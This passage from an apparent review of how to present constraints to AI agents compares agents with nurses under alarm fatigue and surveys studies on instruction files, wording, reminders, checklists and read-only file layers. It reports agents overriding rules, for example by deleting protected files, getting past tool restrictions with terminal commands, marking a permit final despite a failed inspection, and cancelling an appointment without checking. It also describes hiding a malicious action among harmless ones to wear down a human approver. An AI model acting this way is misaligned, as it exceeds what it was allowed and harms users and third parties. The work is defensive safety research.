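Nurses become less alert over a long shift, but an agent's parameters stay the same throughout a run, so it does not tire. Mind wandering also has no obvious counterpart in a model that processes its whole prompt at every call. If an agent neglects a warning late in a job, the cause must be in the text it receives.

Repeated notices could still lose their effect within one context window. After twenty notices that did not matter, an agent might infer that the next will not matter either, much as nurses learn to discount alarms. Or it might ignore the next notice because it is copying its own earlier behaviour, as models seem to do with bulleted lists. Both would look like habituation, the human tendency to notice a familiar warning less. But both should disappear when a new session starts without the earlier notices, while a nurse's fatigue would remain even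 if the alarm log were cleared.

None of the agent experiments described so far tested this by repeating a notice and varying how often it applied. Xiao's false restriction notices appeared in separate tasks, so agents could not learn from a series of them.

An alarm is triggered by a pattern in a noisy signal, while a note such as `README.txt` describes the restriction and who imposed it. Suppose that 5% of folders are under legal hold and all of these have a note, and that 1% of the other folders have an out-of-date note. The probability that a folder with a note is protected is then 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.01), or 84%. Notes can therefore be reliable even when protected folders are rare. An agent that ignores a note it has read lacks the justification a nurse has for ignoring an alarm that is wrong nineteen times in twenty.

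The results from human research most likely to apply to AI agents are those that don't depend on eyesight or fatigue. People and models both leave out serious findings when the task is narrow, and both obey less when obeying blocks their goal. Advice about size, colour and capitals has weaker support, at least for agents that read text. A more prominent file name made no difference in tests by Engländer and colleagues.

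### People who approve agents' actions

Human limits do apply to the people who supervise agents. Many harnesses pause before a risky action and ask a person to approve it. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) simulated a reviewer who catches every dangerous action up to some number of requests, then loses two percentage points of reliability with each further request, down to a floor of 20%. With a capacity of 25 requests, the reviewer reaches that floor at the 65th. The simulation used 125 actions by coding agents, such as deleting files or deploying software. Turan had labelled most of them as needing approval or as too dangerous to allow.

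| Requests before reliability falls | Safest share of actions to refer | Dangerous actions let through at that share | Dangerous actions let through if the person reviews everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Asking for approval of every action was less safe than asking about only some, because reviewing routine requests left less attention for dangerous ones. An attacker could exploit this by hiding one malicious action among harmless ones. With a cautious filter that sent 88% of routine actions for review, 50 harmless actions were enough to get the malicious one approved 40% of the time. With a filter that sent 26%, the attack began to work only at about 100 harmless actions.

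These results follow from the fatigue curve Turan assumed, and the high failure rates partly reflect a weak filter and a deliberately difficult set of actions. Turan knew of no study that had measured such a curve in people who review agents' actions. Research on alarms makes some decline likely but provides little evidence of how fast it would be.

Even a rested reviewer can miss targets because they are rare. If an agent is nearly always right, its harmful requests will be as rare as weapons in luggage, and approving requests without looking closely will nearly always turn out well. A more reliable agent would make fewer harmful requests, but the reviewer might miss a larger share of them.

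## How to present constraints to agents

The legal-hold note can fail in five ways, and no single measure addresses them all. If the agent never opens the note, its instructions have to tell it to look, or a tool has to display the restriction. If compaction removes the note, the harness has to put it back, as constraint pinning does. Clearer wording and reminders may help if the agent overlooks the note or gives it little weight. If the agent considers the rule and overrides it, a tool has to block the action.

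Repeating a rule may not help when an agent prioritizes finishing the job. *Do Coding Agents Follow AGENTS.md?* (Tsuchida, Fan and colleagues, 2026) cites a test by Yang, He and Zhou on open-source projects with rules about AI contributions. When a rule required the agent to decline the job, none of the four models ever complied, even when the prompt included the rule's exact text.

### Length, position and number of files

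Common advice is to keep a coding agent's instruction file, such as `CLAUDE.md` or `AGENTS.md`, under about 300 lines, and Anthropic recommends putting instructions at the end of long prompts. *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files*, published in May 2026, tested how the structure of these files affects compliance in 1,650 Claude Code sessions. The files included an instruction to begin every function the agent wrote or changed with the comment `// @tracked`, and a program checked 16,050 functions for the comment. Without the file, no model added it.

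The experiment varied four features of the files, with 50 sessions per condition. The table shows the percentage of functions in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed the rule.

| Feature | Versions tested | Compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the file | 25, 100, 250 and 500 lines | 60, 65, 68 and 64% |
| Position of the rule in a 250-line file | Five places from top to bottom | 68, 63, 64, 64 and 62% |
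| Number of instruction files | One, two and four | 68, 68 and 62% |
| Contradictory rule in another file | Absent and present | 64 and 64% |

File length, the rule's position, the number of files and contradictions had no detectable effect. For length and contradictions, the data favoured "no effect" by about 10 to 1 and 19 to 1 respectively. For position and number of files, the data cannot rule out differences of up to about six percentage points. Shortening a 500-line file or moving a rule to the end is therefore unlikely to help much. The test did not cover files of several thousand lines, and because its rule was trivial, it cannot show whether agents would follow a serious rule more reliably.

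Compliance changed more within a session. The odds of compliance fell by an average of 5.6% with each additional function the agent wrote. At that rate, ten more functions would take compliance from 75% to about 63%. The study did not plan to test for this pattern, so it needs independent confirmation. The pattern also varied by task. When agents built an analytics dashboard, 98% of the first three functions in its component files followed the rule, but only 14% did from the sixteenth function onwards. When they added a login system, compliance did not decline overall.

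In sessions where the agent left out the comment at least once, it typically first did so at the fourth function, but still added the comment to 55% of later functions. Repeating the rule during the work or checking the code automatically would target this decline more directly than rearranging the file, but the study tested neither.

### Wording and emphasis

In November 2026, Tsuchida and colleagues tested four wordings of almost the same rule. They added the rule to the instruction files of 86 coding tasks and ran each task three times per wording. The direct form began "Add the comment". Another version added a reason, that the company's audit system used the comment to find functions an agent had touched. The conditional form began "If you add or modify a Python function", and the prohibition began "Never add or modify a Python function without". The table shows the percentage of sessions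 in which every function complied.

| Model | Direct | With a reason | Conditional | Prohibition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 78 | 77 | 64 | 71 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 72 | 49 | 36 | 17 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 7 | 20 | 1 | 0 |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

All four forms require the same action, so the content of the rule cannot explain these differences. The conditional form did worse than the direct one in all three models that showed a clear effect. Tsuchida and colleagues suggest this is because the agent first has to judge whether the condition applies, which would fit the prediction that extra processing increases neglect. But they tested only one sentence per form, so the differences may come from the particular sentences they used.

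*Think Before You Act* (2026) recommends giving agents reasons for rules and stating what they should do instead of what they should not, partly because research on people finds that they comply more reliably with rules they understand. The coding test supports phrasing rules positively. It does not support giving reasons as a general practice, since including a reason helped one model, hurt another and made no difference to Claude Opus 5.

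An audit system is also a low-stakes reason to follow a constraint, and citing a serious consequence might have a different effect. The closest evidence on agents is mixed. Several models were less willing to take an action they knew was irreversible, but mentioning a small fine lowered compliance in the purchasing experiment.

Capital letters have even less direct support. According to *Harness Engineering* (2026), the built-in prompts of Claude Code, Codex and two other coding agents mark rules with words such as IMPORTANT and NEVER. Mistral Vibe instead puts its rules in named sections, one for instructions that nobody may override and one for defaults that users may change. The paper does not test whether either approach works. Mittal's successful prompts combined a capitalised heading with a closing reminder, so they cannot show what the capitals contributed.

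### Rules that someone can check

Some rules set a target that a reader of the transcript can count, such as a maximum length, while others describe a manner, such as being careful. In *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked*, Nepal, Soh and colleagues (2027) compared the two kinds in a randomised trial of career guidance, where participants reflected on their plans either with a GPT-4o agent or in a written survey. They coded all 17,930 turns of the agent's conversations and compared them with its instructions, which the trial's designers had rewritten halfway through.

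| Instruction | Countable? | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Keep replies to one or two sentences | Yes | 72% of replies complied |
| Follow the closing script | Yes | The script appeared in 98% of sessions |
| Ask one question at a time | Yes | About 40% of replies asked several |
| Collect at least 15 responses | Yes | 7% of sessions reached 15 |
| Do not automatically validate what the user says | No | 52% of replies contained praise or approval |
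| Ask gently challenging questions | No | 1.2% of replies challenged the user |

The agent followed only countable rules, but it broke other countable rules. The instruction to challenge users seems to have had no effect, because the agent challenged them in 1.1% of replies under the earlier prompt, which did not ask for it. The participants changed along with the prompt, which weakens the comparison. Compliance with the length limit fell from 82% early in a session to 62% after the fifteenth turn, much as compliance fell in the coding sessions.

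The agent may have followed the countable rules because they were also more specific. Nepal and colleagues say that rewriting a rule in countable terms means someone will notice when it fails, but they do not promise that it will improve compliance. They suggest replacing "do not be overly agreeable" with a limit of one approving phrase per reply. GPT-4o is an old model, and newer ones may follow instructions about manner better, but developers would still need to measure this.

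*Do They Do as They Are Told?* (Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues, 2026) reports similar evidence from real software projects. The study used scripts to check individual instructions from 621 versions of agents' instruction files against 6,541 sets of changes that agents had made. Agents followed the instructions more often than not, but compliance split sharply between instructions they followed consistently and others they essentially never followed. Because the scripts could measure only checkable instructions, this split shows that making an instruction checkable was not enough to ensure that agents followed it.

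### Reminders

*ForesightSafety-SAGE* (Jia, Tong and colleagues, 2026) tested a general safety reminder on 12 models in 1,072 simulated work scenarios. Another model played a user who pressed the agent for up to four turns to cut corners. One version of the prompt strictly prohibited actions outside normal operations and included the sentence "You must pay attention to the safety risks of your own actions." The other version described the agent as trusted to operate independently.

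Agents behaved unsafely in 47% of runs overall. Most did so less often with the reminder, though the two Claude models had little room to improve because their rates were already below 10%. There was no neutral prompt for comparison, so it is unclear how much of the difference came from the reminder and how much from telling the other agents they were trusted.

The reminder helped least with misleading information and long tasks, which were also among the most dangerous categories. A general reminder to be safe does not indicate which source to trust when one is misleading. Agents acted unsafely in 78% of scenarios with misleading context. In one, a summary listed a building as having passed all its inspections. The agent opened the original records, which showed that a fire-safety inspection was still outstanding, and then marked the permit as final anyway.

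General reminders also work less well when there are several rules. Mittal found that in prompts with one to five rules, a closing reminder to follow all the instructions raised the share of responses obeying every rule by only 2 to 6 percentage points on average. The effect ranged from a 25-point gain to a 20-point loss, depending on the model and the amount of other work. Those extremes are unreliable because each combination had only about ten prompts, but a reminder that names the relevant rule seems safer.

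A reminder just before an irreversible step would be the closest equivalent to a sign on a dangerous door. None of these experiments directly compared such a reminder with one given at the start. The best evidence comes from Zhou and colleagues, who added a question at the final review page. It helped mainly when the crucial fact was on the same page, which suggests the reminder should repeat the fact as well as ask the question.

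Agents may ignore reminders that appear too often. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes a harness that adds reminders after particular events, such as a failed command. Some reminders can appear only once per run, and others two or three times. These limits resemble the advice on alarm fatigue, but the paper presents them as a design choice and does not measure their effect.

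### Checklists before a change

*PolicyGuard* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) is the most direct test of a checklist. Its agents served airline customers under a written company policy, which was always in the system prompt. Whenever an agent tried to change something, such as a booking, a separate call to the same model read the whole conversation and marked each item on a checklist as met or not met. If any item was not met, this call blocked the change and gave the agent its next step. Actions that only looked up information were not checked.

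The table shows the percentage of tasks that agents handled correctly in all four attempts. "Fixed code" is an existing safeguard that checks only the details of the requested change.

| Agent | Check | All tasks | Should refuse | Should act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | None | 46 | 75 | 19 |
| GPT-5.4 | Fixed code | 52 | 88 | 19 |
| GPT-5.4 | Checklist | 58 | 100 | 19 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | None | 72 | 96 | 50 |
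| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Fixed code | 58 | 100 | 19 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Checklist | 78 | 100 | 58 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | None | 48 | 75 | 23 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Fixed code | 44 | 79 | 12 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Checklist | 60 | 100 | 23 |

The checklist improved refusals without making agents fail more of the tasks they should have completed. It also worked better than asking the acting agent to review its own step with the same checklist. It is less certain that the checklist itself helped, because a verifier with only the policy text also helped a little, and the difference between the two verifiers was not statistically significant.

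The verifier needed the conversation in its prompt. When Kang and colleagues removed the conversation from the prompt of the verifier that had the policy text but no checklist, agents completed none of the tasks that required a change. When they gave the checklist verifier the list without the full policy, it blocked 60% of GPT-5.4's attempted changes, compared with 44% when it had both. The policy helped it recognise when an item did not apply.

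A checklist can also help when the agent never opened a note, because an item can require the agent to look something up before answering. If the item asks only whether the agent knows of any restriction, an agent that hasn't read `README.txt` can truthfully answer no.

An agent can also write its own checklist. In *LCO*, Wan, Chen and colleagues (2026) had models list three to five safety rules for a task before starting, then generate and compare several possible actions. This reduced GPT-4's unsafe behaviour from 22% of cases to 7%. GPT-4 is now very old, and the result combines the effects of the list and the search for safer actions. Such a list might include "do not delete protected files", but it could not identify which files are protected.

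### Safeguards that do not depend on attention

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) collected 290 public reports of agents misusing file access. In 38 of them the agent had ignored an instruction, and in 28 compaction had removed one. Of the incidents and demonstrated attacks with a known outcome, 40% caused a loss that was not fully recoverable.

They then built YoloFS, a layer between the agent and the computer's files. It has three functions:

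- **Showing effects.** After each command, the agent sees which files the command created, changed or deleted.
- **Undoing changes.** The layer holds all changes in a separate store until the user accepts them, and the agent can return to any earlier state.
- **Refusing access.** The user can set rules for a file or folder, such as read-only, that apply whatever command the agent uses. The agent cannot change these rules.

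In 11 tests, a routine command did hidden damage. For example, a program for tidying code also deleted documentation. Without YoloFS, Claude Code did nothing to prevent the damage in ten of the tests. With YoloFS, it noticed and reversed the damage in eight. In the other three, it mistook the changes for part of the job, but the user could still reject them. On 112 ordinary file tasks, agents with YoloFS succeeded as often as those without it and interrupted the user 0.4 times per task instead of 0.9.

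An agent that deletes `old-mail` to free space means to delete it, so showing it a list of deleted files would help little, as in the three tests where the damage looked intended. Holding the deletion for review would keep the mailboxes recoverable, but it would free no space until the user accepted it, and the user may not know about the legal hold. Making the folder read-only would protect it from both deliberate and accidental deletion.

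Blocking particular commands is less reliable. An agent can delete a file in many ways, and in 77 of the reports that Zhong and colleagues studied, terminal commands got around a restriction on the harness's own file tools. Checking whether a command is valid solves a different problem. *Look Before You Leap* (Althoubi, 2026) describes a check that catches 96% of invalid commands before they run, with a false-alarm rate of 10%, but it would pass a correctly written command to delete `old-mail`.

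### What extra protection costs

One more short warning would add little to the text an agent already receives. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) found that tool descriptions made up 77% of the text in a request from Claude Code, while the system prompt made up only 13%. One tool's description was about 19,000 characters long, twice the length of the system prompt. Rules do more harm when they require continuous tracking or take effort away from the task. When Mittal added a formatting rule and a reminder to multiple-choice questions, accuracy fell by 6 to 10 percentage points.

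Needless stops make an agent less useful, as the fixed code did for Claude Sonnet 4.6 in the airline test. They can also lead people to remove protection. In 80 of the 290 reports about file misuse, the user had allowed actions without reviewing them. In an example from *The Memory Trap* (2026), an agent asked for confirmation before deleting a minor scheduled job, and the user replied that it did not need to ask. The agent saved a general note not to ask before destructive actions. In a later task about two appointments that looked like duplicates, it cancelled one without checking in all ten runs, and a family member lost her last chance to enrol in a programme. Without the note, it checked first and left the appointment alone in all ten runs.

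A safeguard can also create false confidence. The airline checklist produced the right refusal in all 24 tasks that required one, but a perfect score on 24 tasks is compatible with a failure rate of up to about 12%. A compliance report based only on countable rules does not cover the other rules, and an agent's own report may be false.

### Rewriting the legal-hold note

Suppose the original `README.txt` reads: "These files are under legal hold. Nobody may delete or alter them until the legal department lifts the hold."

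A better version starts with the company's standing instructions to the agent:

> Run `hold-status` on every folder you plan to delete. Delete only folders marked `free`. If you cannot reach the target, report how much space is still needed. A partial clean-up is acceptable.

The note itself becomes:

> Keep every file in `old-mail` unchanged, because these files are under legal hold. Only the legal department can lift the hold, not the person who gave you this task. Deletion is permanent and would destroy evidence in a lawsuit. To confirm this notice, run `hold-status old-mail`. If the disk needs more space, leave this folder alone and report the shortfall.

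The company also changes its tools. The command that lists folders by size now prints each one's hold status beside it, and the harness pins the standing instructions. The file system makes `old-mail` read-only until the legal department releases it.

| Change | Failure it addresses | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Standing instruction to run a named command | Note never opened | Agents obeyed rules from the user far more often than rules in documents. The airline checklists also required look-ups, and a log can show whether the agent ran the command. |
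| Pinned instructions | Rule lost from the context | Pinning eliminated violations after compaction in *Governance Decay*. |
| Hold status beside each folder's size | Note never opened or not noticed | Agents mainly use information that answers the question they are working on. |
| "Keep every file unchanged" | Note not noticed or given little weight | Direct wording did better than a prohibition for two of the models that Tsuchida and colleagues tested, on a trivial rule. |
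| Who can lift the hold | Rule overridden for the user | No direct test. Some agents reject text that did not come from the user, so this line may not persuade them. |
| "Deletion is permanent" | Note given little weight | Several models acted less often in Pochampally's scenarios when the action was irreversible. |
| "Would destroy evidence in a lawsuit" | Note given little weight | Human analogy only: people take a hazard more seriously when a warning spells out the consequences. |
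| A command to confirm the notice | Note dismissed as out of date | Checking an official record helped agents in Xiao's tests, though much less in the second set. |
| Permission to report a shortfall | Rule overridden to meet the target | Leading models acted unsafely several times as often when they had no safe way to fulfil a request. |
| Read-only folder | All five | It does not depend on what the agent reads or decides. |

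Showing the status of every folder may also keep an agent from repeating a correct action where it isn't allowed. In *Correct Precedents Induce Policy Violations in On-Device LLM Agents* (2026), models decided which items in a queue to release. After correctly releasing one item, every model tested was more likely to release a similar item that the rules restricted. An agent that has just deleted a folder whose hold had ended could make the same error with `old-mail`. The paper attributes the error to the model copying its earlier action and predicts that stating each item's status should remove the effect.

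The new note has no words in all capitals and doesn't state the size of a possible fine. The file keeps its ordinary name, since a more prominent one did not help in the tests by Engländer and colleagues. The note is still useful even though the folder is read-only, because an agent that is blocked without explanation may waste time looking for another way to delete the files.

Most of these changes depend on someone entering the hold in the company's register. If the legal department writes a note but forgets to enter the hold there, `hold-status` could mark the folder `free` and make the deletion look safe. The command should return `unknown` for any folder that nobody has reviewed, and the file system should keep such folders read-only.
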